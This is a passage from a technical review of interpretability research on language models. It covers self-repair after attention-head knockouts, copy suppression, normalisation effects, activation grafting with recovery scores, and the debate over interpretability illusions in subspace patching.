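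Later heads can respond to a knockout even when they make up for only a small share of it. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the surviving heads outside the copy-suppression group (heads that lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict) added a net 0.07 to the logit difference after the knockout. Gupta and colleagues then took 34 of the heads that had responded most helpfully and fixed them at their clean outputs. With these heads fixed, the logit difference fell by 0.88, slightly more than the direct loss, instead of 0.58. Their responses had been offsetting part of the loss, even though the net change across all the surviving heads was small. Opposing changes in other heads may have cancelled much of their contribution, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

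Model size cannot be the only factor in how much later layers repair. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in a model with 7 billion parameters, compared with 32% in the Pythia model of nearly the same size. The cause of this gap is unclear because the two experiments also used different tasks and replacement values, and one removed whole layers while the other removed selected heads.

Gupta and colleagues also tested two models outside these families. When they removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, later parts of the model restored 0.97 of the logit difference. When they removed many more heads, the direct loss alone would have put the wrong name ahead, but the right name still led on average. They also found repair in Llama 3.1 8B.

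In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, four other recent models. They worked mainly with units smaller than a head, such as single MLP neurons. Each model classified statements as true or false, and one or two neurons in each strongly influenced its answer. The researchers replaced these neurons' activations with those from a matching statement with the opposite answer.

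As the signal from the main neurons weakened, 52 of the 81 later units tested moved in the direction that offsets the loss, 16 moved in the direction that adds to it, and 13 showed no reliable response. The units were chosen because they write toward or against words for truth and falsehood, so the same proportions may not hold for the rest of the model.

Even with these responses, the swap reduced the models' combined score on true and false statements by 53% to 57%. Part of that drop comes from spoofing, because the replacement values point toward the opposite verdict. The experiment therefore shows that later units in these models can offset a change, but it does not give a repair percentage to compare with the figures for attention heads.

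A different test found little sign of backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how four models represent whether something is alive. In each model, the researchers identified a set of connections that was enough to reproduce most of the full model's behaviour. They then removed all of these connections and searched the rest of the model for another set that could do the same job. The search found almost nothing in any of the four models.

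The paper notes that the search could have missed a backup spread over a very large number of connections. Removing a whole circuit is also a harsher test than removing the three Name Movers. The heads that detect the repeated name still worked after the Name Movers were removed, so the backup heads could still use their information. If a backup for animacy depends on earlier steps in the same way, removing the whole circuit would disable it too.

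### Whether repair hides important heads

Researchers usually knock out components to decide which ones matter, but they disagree about how much repair distorts the results. McGrath and colleagues warn that a ranking by total effect does not fully reflect how the intact model works, and that more important components are more likely to withstand ablation. If they are right, ranking errors will tend to affect the components researchers most want to find. They also point out that repair is usually incomplete, so knockouts still provide some information.

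Rushing and Nanda are less worried about the search for circuits. To decide whether a head belongs in a circuit, researchers only need to know that it is important, not exactly how large its effect is. Rushing and Nanda argue that importance is heavy-tailed, with a few heads mattering far more than the rest. A knockout could therefore considerably understate these heads' effects and still leave them at the top of the ranking.

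A simple calculation shows when this works. Let $a$ and $b$ be the sizes of the direct effects of two heads, A and B, and let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the shares of those effects that later components make up for. Suppose that neither head affects the answer in any other way. Knocking out A then changes the score by $a(1 - s_A)$, and likewise for B. As long as $s_A$ is below 1, head A ranks above head B if

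$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{1 - s_B}{1 - s_A}$$

If the two shares are equal, the right side is 1 and the ranking stays correct however large the repair. If they differ, the ranking can be wrong. For example, if later components make up for 70% of A's direct effect and none of B's, A's direct effect must be more than 3.3 times as large as B's for A to rank above B. With 95% repair, it must be more than 20 times as large. If the repair of A is complete, A looks unimportant however much it contributes. The argument therefore requires both a heavy tail and repair of the most important heads that is well short of complete.

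The evidence for the heavy tail is weaker than it first appears. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of ablation studies, concludes that a few heads are critical and most are dispensable. It draws on 2019 studies of translation models and BERT, an early language model. In one translation model with 48 heads, removing any one of 17 heads reduced quality substantially, and removing any one of another 13 reduced it moderately. Those 30 heads are nearly two thirds of the total, so the effects are not very concentrated.

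These studies also measured a head's importance by removing it, so a head would count as dispensable if the rest of the model made up for its loss. The results therefore cannot show that removing a head with a large direct effect still has a noticeable effect after the rest of the model compensates.

On the indirect object task, repair of the most important heads is close to complete. The three Name Movers have the strongest direct effects toward the right name in GPT-2 small, but removing them together lowered the logit difference by 5% in one experiment and raised it by about 1% in the other. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that repair can be complete, or more than complete, on narrow sets of prompts, and that uneven repair can lead researchers to misjudge borderline heads. This exception is serious because much circuit research uses such prompt sets. The argument is stronger for general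 text, where repair is usually partial, although head 20.14 in Pythia-410M may be an exception there.

The total effect can also change sign between models. Removing the retrieval heads raised the logit difference by 0.23 in Pythia-1B and lowered it by 0.58 in Pythia-12B, although the direct losses were similar. From the total effect alone, one would conclude that these heads hurt the smaller model and help the larger one, but their direct contribution favours the right name in both.

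McGrath and colleagues recommend examining the changes in later layers as well as the total effect of a knockout. This means measuring a head's direct effect before dismissing the head as unimportant. If the direct effect is large but the total effect is small, the next step is to find out which later components changed.

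## What produces the compensation

Knocking out a head can reduce the model's support for the answer by less than the head had been contributing. A later component may write more toward the answer or less against it, or the final normalisation may enlarge whatever remains in the sum. These reactions have different triggers, and only the first resembles a backup taking over from the missing head.

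### Backup heads

On the indirect object task, backup heads copy "Mary" when the Name Movers don't. In the usual account, heads in earlier layers write the information needed to pick the right name into the residual stream. The Name Movers use it to copy the name, and their output makes later heads attend less to that name. If a knockout removes that output, the later heads still receive the original information and copy the name themselves.

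Rushing and Nanda tested this account by giving the backup heads the residual stream that the Name Movers receive, in place of their normal input. The backup heads then began to copy names. The information they need is therefore present before the Name Movers act, and something added between that point and the backup heads normally suppresses their copying. The test doesn't identify the source of the suppression, because giving a head the earlier stream is equivalent to zeroing every head and MLP in between.

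In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found evidence in GPT-2 small's weights that the Name Movers are at least partly responsible for the compensation. For 141 names, they multiplied the matrices that determine what a Name Mover writes by the matrices that determine where a later head attends. The product gives the later head's preference among the names once a Name Mover has copied one. Backup heads tended to avoid the copied name, while the Negative Name Movers attended to it more.

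Backup heads are partly active even in the intact model. Gong and colleagues looked at head 10.6, which gives "Mary" an attention weight of 0.29 before any knockout. Its direct contribution to the logit difference is only +0.07 at that point, rising to +0.21 after the main Name Movers are knocked out. One such head replaces little of what three Name Movers contributed, so several have to respond together.

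It is still unclear exactly what the backup heads respond to, but for most of them the relevant signal must lie in directions other than the vector that raises the logit of "Mary". That vector was the obvious candidate, since its presence would indicate that earlier heads had already raised the logit. McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the Name Movers' signal along that vector from the queries of later heads, and this made little difference to most backup heads.

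Gupta and colleagues took the heads that retrieve the right name and removed their output from the inputs of selected backup heads only. A full knockout of the same retrieval heads had raised the backup heads' contributions, but this selective removal left them nearly unchanged or slightly lower on average. The trigger may therefore reach the backup heads through other components. This seems to conflict with the direct link that McDougall and colleagues found in the weights, but the two groups chose their backup heads differently, and the link may vary between heads.

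### Copy suppression

The Negative Name Movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, help by writing less against "Mary" once the Name Movers are gone.

McDougall and colleagues traced this to a general behaviour they call copy suppression. Given the text "All's fair in love and", early layers predict "love". Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. The head acts only when the residual stream already contains a prediction and the predicted token has appeared earlier in the text.

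The head's weights fit this description. McDougall and colleagues gave head 10.7 queries representing predicted tokens, and for 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head's strongest match was the same token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, a token the head attended to was among the ten whose logits it lowered most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text remained.

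On the indirect object task, the Name Movers supply the prediction that triggers the suppression. McDougall and colleagues replaced the signal that the two Negative Name Movers receive from the Name Movers with one from a prompt with unrelated names. The two heads then attended to "Mary" and "John" about equally, with an average difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. With no strong prediction to suppress, they no longer push specifically against the correct name.

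To measure how much of the repair comes from this release, McDougall and colleagues knocked out the Name Movers and compared each later head's contribution to the logit difference before and after. The two Negative Name Movers accounted for 39% of the summed change. This figure is a share of the repair, not of the original loss, and comes from one task in one small model.

Suppression can also produce repair in the opposite direction, when the missing head is one that lowers predictions. Without head 10.7, the prediction it would have lowered stays strong, so head 11.10 suppresses that prediction more. A researcher who knocks out head 10.7 alone will therefore underestimate how much it suppresses predictions.

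Once a suppressing head has stopped writing against the answer, it can help further only by writing toward it. Gupta and colleagues call the amount the head subtracts in the intact model the standing suppression. This was about 1.1 logits (25% of the logit difference) in Pythia-410M and 0.2 logits (5%) in Pythia-12B. For a direct loss of 0.5, releasing this suppression offset about 73% of the loss in the smaller model and little more than 10% in the larger one. Much of the decline in repair with size on this task therefore comes from larger models having less suppression to release.

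Gupta and colleagues also prevented the responses, which is stronger evidence than observing them. In Pythia-410M, knocking out the retrieval heads had raised the logit difference by 0.07. With selected backup heads fixed at their clean outputs, the same knockout lowered the logit difference by 0.08. With the copy-suppression heads fixed as well, it lowered the difference by 0.73, close to the full direct loss of 0.80.

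In Pythia-1.4B, by contrast, fixing the backup heads turned a rise of 0.03 into a fall of 0.35, and fixing the suppression heads as well added only 0.11. The order in which the researchers fixed the two groups could explain part of the difference between the models, but the results suggest that the main mechanism can differ even within a model family.

### Erasure by MLP layers

Copy suppression is one form of erasure, in which a later component counteracts what an earlier one wrote. MLP layers do this too. Suppose an early head adds $x$ to a logit and a later MLP adds $-0.7x$ in response. Zeroing the head also removes the MLP's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$ and self-repair is $0.7x$.

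Rushing and Nanda call the removal of this opposition anti-erasure. It happens only if the MLP responds to the head itself. If some third component triggers both the head and the MLP, removing the head leaves the MLP's $-0.7x$ in place, and the logit falls by the full $x$.

McGrath and colleagues give two simple functions that show how erasure differs from a backup. Let the output be $y = x + f$, where $x$ is normally equal to some input $u$. With complete erasure, $f$ is always $-x$, so the output is always zero. With a complete backup, $f$ is zero while $x$ equals $u$ and becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, so the output is always $u$. Removing $x$ leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though $x$ had supplied the entire output in the backup case and never influenced it in the erasure case.

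How researchers should interpret a small total effect depends on what produces the compensation. A knockout understates the work that the head does in the intact model if a backup compensates for its loss. If the cause is erasure, a total effect of $0.3x$ is arguably the right measure of the head's net contribution, and the direct effect overstates it. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from the self-repair figure alone.

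In the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied, the source of the compensation changed with depth. Changes in later attention layers contributed considerably more after knockouts of earlier layers. By layer 22 of 32, the MLPs' response was the better predictor of the compensation, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLPs that pushed the leading answer down less.

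Rushing and Nanda studied compensation by single MLP neurons. They knocked out head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, just before the final MLP layer, and picked the 2% of tokens where that layer repaired the most. On most of these tokens, the neuron that contributed most to the repair had been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the knockout. The layer as a whole usually raised that logit, so looking only at the layer's total would have hidden the neuron's erasure.

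A few neurons can produce much of the compensation. When Rushing and Nanda knocked out head 30.8 in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved vary from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens.

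These few neurons don't account for everything the layer does. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of neurons hardly change after a knockout, while the other 40% change by small amounts that largely cancel out. So the few largest helpful changes can add up to more than the whole layer's repair. Not all helpful neurons are erasers. In Llama-7B, among the neurons that repaired the most, only the top one typically wrote against the correct token in the intact model.

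### The final normalisation

Some repair happens even when no later head or MLP responds. Consider a head in the last layer of a Pythia model, whose output goes straight to the final sum. Let $S$ be the normalisation divisor in the clean run and $S'$ the divisor after the knockout. Let $L$ be the vector whose dot product with the normalised stream gives the correct token's logit, ignoring constants. In the clean run,

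$$\text{logit} = \frac{\langle r, L \rangle}{S}$$

The knockout changes the sum by $\Delta c$, the new head output minus the old one. The head's direct effect, measured with the clean divisor, is $\Delta\mathrm{DE} = \langle \Delta c, L\rangle / S$. The new logit is therefore

$$\text{logit}' = \frac{\langle r, L\rangle + \langle \Delta c, L\rangle}{S'} = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\text{logit} + \Delta\mathrm{DE})$$

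Subtracting the old logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

The left-hand term is the gain from enlarging the logit that was already there, and the other is the head's own loss, enlarged by the same factor. Suppose the logit is 10, the knockout directly removes 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. Then

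$$\Delta\text{logit} = 0.02 \times 10 + 1.02 \times (-0.5) = 0.20 - 0.51 = -0.31$$

The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale makes up for 38% of the direct loss. A ratio of about 1.053 would make up for all of it, and real knockouts can reach that. Rushing and Nanda report that zeroing a last-layer head in Pythia-160M can shrink the length of the residual stream by around 5%. Zeroing such a head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, although the head had been writing toward that token.

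The divisor usually shrinks because components tend to write in similar directions. If a head strongly promotes the correct token, its output probably points in a similar direction to most of the rest of the sum, so removing it shortens the sum. The replacement output is unlikely to point in that direction and lengthen the sum again.

Rescaling restores no information, because it multiplies every logit by the same factor. This makes the model more confident but leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. Rescaling also matters less when researchers measure the logit difference, because the formula then uses the gap between two logits instead of the full logit. With a logit difference of 3.56, a direct loss of 1.5 and the same ratio of 1.02, the repair is $0.02 \times (3.56 - 1.5)$, or about 0.04.

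Measurements on the indirect object task agree. Gupta and colleagues removed ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL and measured 0.97 logits of repair. The release of copy suppression supplied 0.32 and the other heads and MLPs supplied 0.51, leaving about 0.14 for normalisation. The 0.51 includes MLP neurons that stopped opposing the answer, so it isn't all due to backup heads. Excluding normalisation, copy suppression accounts for 39% of the repair, the same as in GPT-2 small. This match may be a coincidence, since the two studies count different components.

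On general text, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers and models. They treat this as a rough indication, since it covers only the 2% of tokens where each head contributes most. Because they capped each token's figure at 100%, the average could also come from complete repair on about 30% of those tokens.

Elsewhere, the paper also describes the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is different from a share of the direct effect. If later parts of the model make up for 60% of a head's direct effect, then 30% of the direct effect is half of the self-repair.

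### Redistribution of attention

The mechanisms above respond to the loss of a head's output. Compensation can also happen inside a head, when a change earlier in the model, such as the loss of an S-Inhibition Head, alters where the head attends. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair.

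The compensation follows from the softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to sum to one. Suppose a head gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at those positions are 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. If a researcher removes the attention score of the first position, the softmax moves its weight to the second, which holds the same value, and the output is still 1. The same happens if only the second score is removed, so a researcher who tested one score at a time would see no sign that either position matters. Removing both scores moves the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

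Gradients, which estimate the effect of a very small change, have the same weakness. Let $a_j$ be the attention score of position $j$ before the softmax, $s_j$ its weight afterwards, and $g_j$ the rate at which the model's output $z$ changes with that weight. Raising $a_j$ increases $s_j$ at the rate $s_j(1 - s_j)$ and lowers every other weight $s_k$ at the rate $s_j s_k$. Adding up the effects gives

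$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

If every position with substantial weight contributes equally, the differences $g_j - g_k$ between those positions are zero. The remaining positions have weights near zero, so the gradient is close to zero even if the output depends heavily on the shared information.

Edin and colleagues searched for such cases in several language models. They took the 1% of attention weights with the most influence and counted a case when at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal contributions. Every input contained some, and the average per input ranged from 65 to 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the thresholds. In the cases they found, removing the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

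Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes how the gradients are calculated but not the model's output. It recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature, which evens out the weights. With scores of 4, 4 and 0 and the same values as before, multiplying the sum in the formula by $s_j$ gives about 0.0045 for the first position. At a temperature of 2, which Edin and colleagues use, it gives about 0.030, before multiplying by a constant factor of one half. The result is larger because the third position, whose value differs from the others, now has more weight.

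GIM also treats the normalisation divisor as fixed, which removes the rescaling effect, and halves gradients where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. Suppose the input is 3, the query is 4 times the input and the key is 5 times the input. The query times the key is 180, so setting the input to zero removes 180. The estimate from the ordinary gradient is 360, because the input contributes once through the query and again through the key.

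On a benchmark that scores how faithfully a selected set of connections preserves a model's behaviour, GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the next best gradient method tested on every task. On another measure from the same benchmark, which ignores the sign of each connection's effect, GIM did about as well as an older method. For the indirect object task in GPT-2, patching each connection individually scored 2.30, slightly higher than GIM's 2.24.

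These results don't show how much of the gain comes from correcting attention self-repair. In a related test that scored input tokens, Edin and colleagues removed each correction in turn, and removing the temperature change usually mattered less than removing either of the others. The temperature change also assumes that whatever altered one attention score would have altered all the interacting ones, an assumption they call naive. If an earlier head affects only one of two redundant positions, the ordinary small gradient may be correct.

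### Why compensation exists

A language model never has its heads removed in ordinary use, so McGrath and colleagues point out that robustness to such damage looks like a waste of parameters. Wang and colleagues proposed that the backup heads in GPT-2 small came from dropout, a training method that switches off random activations and so rewards a model for spreading a job over several components. McGrath and colleagues later found the Hydra effect in a model trained without dropout or random skipping of layers. The Pythia models were also trained without dropout, and they compensate for knockouts too.

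This rules out dropout as a necessary cause, though McGrath and colleagues go further and conclude that it disproves the dropout hypothesis. Dropout could still strengthen repair in models that use it, and testing that would require training the same model with and without dropout.

They suggest instead that training may sometimes damage components by accident. A model that could cope with such "natural dropout" would learn better, even if the ability had no use after training. They call this a conjecture and offer no direct evidence for it. It also doesn't easily explain why repair shrinks as the Pythia models get larger, unless accidental damage is rarer or less harmful in larger models.

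Rushing and Nanda favour a different idea, iterative inference. On this view, the stream carries a provisional answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads in different layers can do the same job, and the first one usually does it. If a knockout removes that head, the error remains and a later head corrects it. The backup heads fit this idea well, since they also copy names on other kinds of text, where they are not replacing another head.

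Rushing and Nanda also found heads that respond to their own output. When they added the output of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium to that head's input, the head wrote less toward the correct token, and the reduction grew with the amount added. This fits the hypothesis that the output also signals that the task has already been done. Other heads wrote more when they received their own output, which the hypothesis does not obviously predict.

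Other evidence suggests that iterative inference may describe some heads' jobs but not others. The model doesn't seem to compensate for losing induction heads or previous-token heads. Rushing and Nanda suggest this may be because their jobs are so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them. Some circuits also depend on steps in a fixed order, which a later head can't easily repeat. For example, the S-Inhibition Heads redirect the Name Movers.

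The remaining possibility is that repair serves no function. A knockout can produce internal activations that no real input would cause, and the model's response to them may be accidental. Normalisation is the clearest example, because its repair follows from arithmetic and needs no spare component. But normalisation leaves most of the repair on the indirect object task unexplained, and it could not make particular heads start copying the right name.

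Copy suppression is also useful apart from repair, because suppressing wrongly repeated words lowers GPT-2 small's prediction error. Removing head 10.7's direct contribution changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. The repair after a knockout could simply result from the head having less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues do not claim to know why such heads form, and they list overconfidence as one of several possible reasons.

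Gupta and colleagues extend this idea to model size. They calculated the logit difference from the residual stream after each layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, this difference rose above its final value and then fell, while in the two largest it peaked at the output. Smaller models may overshoot the answer and rely on suppression to correct it. During training in four of the models, suppression broadly followed the size of the overshoot. This is a correlation, and the measured overshoot also depends on how the researchers convert intermediate layers into scores.

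*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) proposes that the Hydra effect, induction heads and other phenomena originate in the hierarchical structure of the process that generates the training data. Its experiments track the Hydra effect as it emerges in small models during training. They zero a layer or head and measure how much more the later layers then write toward the correct token. This score rises whether a backup head writes more or an eraser writes less, so on its own it cannot show which of the two the data's structure produces.

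## Grafting a head's output into another run

A knockout damages a run in which the model gets the answer right. In a graft, researchers instead copy a head's output from this clean run into the corrupted run, which lacks the right answer, and measure how much of the answer this restores.

### The procedure and the recovery score

For one head and one pair of prompts, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, such as the Mary prompt. Store the head's output and record the logit difference.
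2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference between the same two names.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the stored one.
4. Let all later layers recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream.
5. Read the new logit difference.

The two prompts have to line up token by token, so that the stored output goes back in at the matching position. The recovery score is the share of the gap between the two runs that the graft closes:

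$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{graft}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3.56 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and the graft raises it to 1.2. The recovery score is then 1.2/3.56, or 34%. The score can fall below zero or exceed 100%. Because later components can change in response to the graft, the score measures a total effect, and the scores of separate heads need not add up to 100%. Averaging the logit differences over many prompt pairs before dividing is safer, since a pair with a tiny gap between its clean and corrupted runs can produce a very large score.

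Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, give a real example from ESM2-8M, a six-layer transformer trained on protein sequences, whose tokens are amino acids. Proteins typically begin with methionine, and the model predicts methionine when the first position is masked. The clean run masks the first position, and the corrupted run masks a later position in the same sequence. The measure is methionine's logit minus the highest competing logit, which averaged 3.73 in the clean runs and −2.10 in the corrupted runs. In the corrupted runs, they then gave one head in the last layer, L6H8, the query it had in the clean run. The measure rose to 1.99, so the recovery score was (1.99 + 2.10)/(3.73 + 2.10), or 70.2%.

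Heimersheim and Nanda call this experiment denoising, and others call it a knock-in. "Causal tracing" sometimes means any graft and sometimes only the original version, which corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings. Because of this ambiguity, Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the name. "Activation patching" and "interchange intervention" refer to copying in either direction, whereas "graft" refers only to copying from the clean run into the corrupted one.

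### What a successful graft shows

A successful graft shows that the head's clean output is enough to restore the answer in this particular corrupted run. The head may still be unable to produce the answer alone, because the rest of the model is also running and may supply much of what is needed.

Heimersheim and Nanda give the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" as an example. The components that make the model answer with a country do the same thing in both runs, and a graft that changes the answer from "America" to "Germany" still relies on them.

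The stored output also depends on what earlier layers did in the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". No other component affects the completion. The corrupted prompt consists of random words.

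Knocking out the head, the neuron or the embedding of either word breaks the completion. Grafting the neuron's clean activation into the corrupted run restores "Prize", but grafting the head's clean output does not, because "Peace" is still missing from that run. The neuron's activation is enough by itself because the neuron computed it from a stream that already held both words. The activation therefore already reflects the head's output, so grafting it doesn't reveal that the head was involved.

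If the corrupted prompt replaces only "Nobel" with a random word, "Peace" is still in place, and grafting the head's output supplies what is missing. The neuron then receives both words and the completion returns, so the same head is sufficient for this corrupted prompt but not for the other. Heimersheim and Nanda note that grafts tend to have low sensitivity, and that using a narrow set of prompts increases it.

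Late components have an advantage in this test. Grafting the whole residual stream at the last token after the final layer always gives 100%, because the model computes its prediction from that vector alone. On the indirect object task, a Name Mover's clean output already reflects the work of the heads that detected the repeated name and of the S-Inhibition Heads. If a set of components passes the test, Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as a cross-section of the circuit. The set carries all the information that the corrupted run lacks, but earlier layers may have produced it.

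### Keeping a circuit and removing the rest

Researchers also use "sufficiency" for a test in which they keep a proposed circuit, ablate everything else, and check whether the model still behaves as before. A graft leaves the other components running, and the grafted output already includes the results of earlier computation in the clean run. When everything else is ablated, the circuit has to do that earlier computation itself.

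Jedryszek and Crook ran both kinds of test on the protein model and got very different results for L6H8. This head attends almost entirely to the start token before every sequence, and its output pushes the prediction toward methionine. This depends on a suitable query, which earlier heads, including L1H8 in the first layer, help build.

The researchers first ablated components only at the masked position. The model predicted methionine for 5% of the sequences with L6H8 alone, 50% with L1H8 alone, and 100% with both heads when L1H8 could influence L6H8's query. Adding the two heads' outputs without that connection gave only 15%. In the grafting experiments, by contrast, L6H8's clean query alone had closed 70.2% of the gap, because it already contained the earlier heads' contributions. Grafting the output of the whole last attention layer at the masked position closed the gap completely.

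The result of a keep-only test depends on how much of the model the researchers remove. In the tests above, the full model still processed the start token. When Jedryszek and Crook ablated everything except the attention in layers 1 and 6 at every position, the model never predicted methionine. When they also kept three early MLPs at the start token, the model predicted methionine for 80.4% of the sequences. These MLPs prepare the information that L6H8 reads.

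A circuit can also pass this test while lacking part of the behaviour. One isolated circuit always predicted methionine at the first position, but it also predicted methionine in 41% of cases at later positions, where the full model never did. The circuit lacked the components that prevent this error, and testing only the first position would not have revealed the omission.

### Recovery from silencing the wrong answer

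With name-swapped prompts, a graft can score 50% without restoring any information about the right answer. Suppose a graft disrupts the corrupted run so badly that the model no longer prefers either name. The logit difference then rises from about −3.56 to zero, and

$$R = \frac{0 - (-3.56)}{3.56 - (-3.56)} = 50\%$$

Heimersheim and Nanda are particularly concerned about this kind of false positive because the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. General damage to the model tends to lower that probability, which raises the logit difference.

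Even a head that copies the right name gets part of its score this way. The Name Mover from the earlier knockout example contributes +1.5 to the logit difference in the clean run and −1.5 in the name-swapped run, so grafting it raises the difference by 3.0, for a score of 42%. Half of that increase comes from removing the head's push toward "John", which zeroing the head in the name-swapped run would also do.

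As a control, researchers can replace the head's output in the corrupted run with zero or a mean and measure how much recovery this gives without any information from the clean run. They can also use a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names. The logit difference then starts near zero, so a graft that only disrupts the model leaves it near zero and scores about 0%. The Name Mover in the example still scores 42% (1.5 out of 3.56), and all of that now comes from its push toward "Mary".

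Switching to the log probability of the right answer does not solve the problem. It also rises when a strong competitor's logit falls.

### Effects near a threshold

The recovery score uses the logit difference because equal contributions can look very different when measured by probability or accuracy. Suppose four heads each add 1.5 to the logit difference, and a researcher grafts their outputs one after another into the name-swapped run. The probabilities below assume that the model chooses only between the two names.

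| Heads grafted | Logit difference | Recovery score | Probability of "Mary" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.56 | 0% | 3% | John |
| 1 | −2.06 | 21% | 11% | John |
| 2 | −0.56 | 42% | 36% | John |
| 3 | 0.94 | 63% | 72% | Mary |
| 4 | 2.44 | 84% | 92% | Mary |

The first head raises the probability by about 8 percentage points and the third by about 36, although they contribute equally. Measured by accuracy, the whole effect appears to come from the third head. A researcher who grafted each head alone and measured accuracy would conclude that none of them mattered.

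Heimersheim and Nanda show the same distortion in a patching experiment on GPT-2 Medium, using a prompt that asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference appears as a jump in probability. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 instead and barely reflects the other changes. They still consider accuracy suitable for confirming a finished circuit, since it measures whether the model gets the answer right.

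In the protein model, the graft that closed 70.2% of the gap made methionine the top prediction in 93.3% of cases, though usually by a smaller margin than in the clean run.

### Grafting part of an activation

Some researchers graft only part of an activation, in order to find where a model represents a single piece of information. They choose a direction, given by a vector $v$ of length one, and replace only the activation's component along it. If the clean activation is $z$ and the corrupted one is $z'$, the result is

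$$z' + \langle z - z',\, v\rangle\, v$$

A common method, distributed alignment search (DAS), finds $v$ by training it to change the model's output in the desired way.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a graft can work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Its simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. The first unit varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero, so only the third carries the signal.

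Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher grafts from a run with input 5, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the first two units. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The output changes because the difference in the first unit has switched on the second, while the third unit, which normally carries the signal, has not changed. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network stores its input along the grafted direction.

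Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. They used DAS to find directions that represent which of the two names comes first, and copied them between prompts with the names in opposite orders. In the table below, 0% means the logit difference stayed the same, and 100% means it fell to zero. A negative figure means the model became more confident in the correct name.

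| What they copied | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later computation can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, all three grafts had similar effects. For the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues dropped the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, and copying the whole activation had the opposite effect. They conclude that the direction in the MLP is probably an illusion. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which suggests that such directions do not depend on the MLP's learned weights.

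In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about distributed representations. They argue that the test also rejects genuine directions. In the three-unit network, they take the third unit, which carries the signal, and keep only the part that affects the output, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Grafting from 5 into 1 along this part gives 1.8 instead of 5.

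That calculation uses the shortened vector without rescaling it, but a graft along a direction requires a vector of length one. The rescaled vector is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and grafting along it changes the output by $(4/\sqrt{5}) \times \sqrt{5} = 4$, which restores the full answer of 5. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the loss larger. The misleading direction has the same readable part after rescaling, so it also passes. The test therefore cannot separate the two directions in this small network, but the example doesn't show that the test wrongly rejects genuine ones.

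Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from real models. The graft that scored 46.7% changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component that moves the logit difference halfway to zero matters even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for training each direction on a single pair of facts, since such a direction may not work for any other pair.

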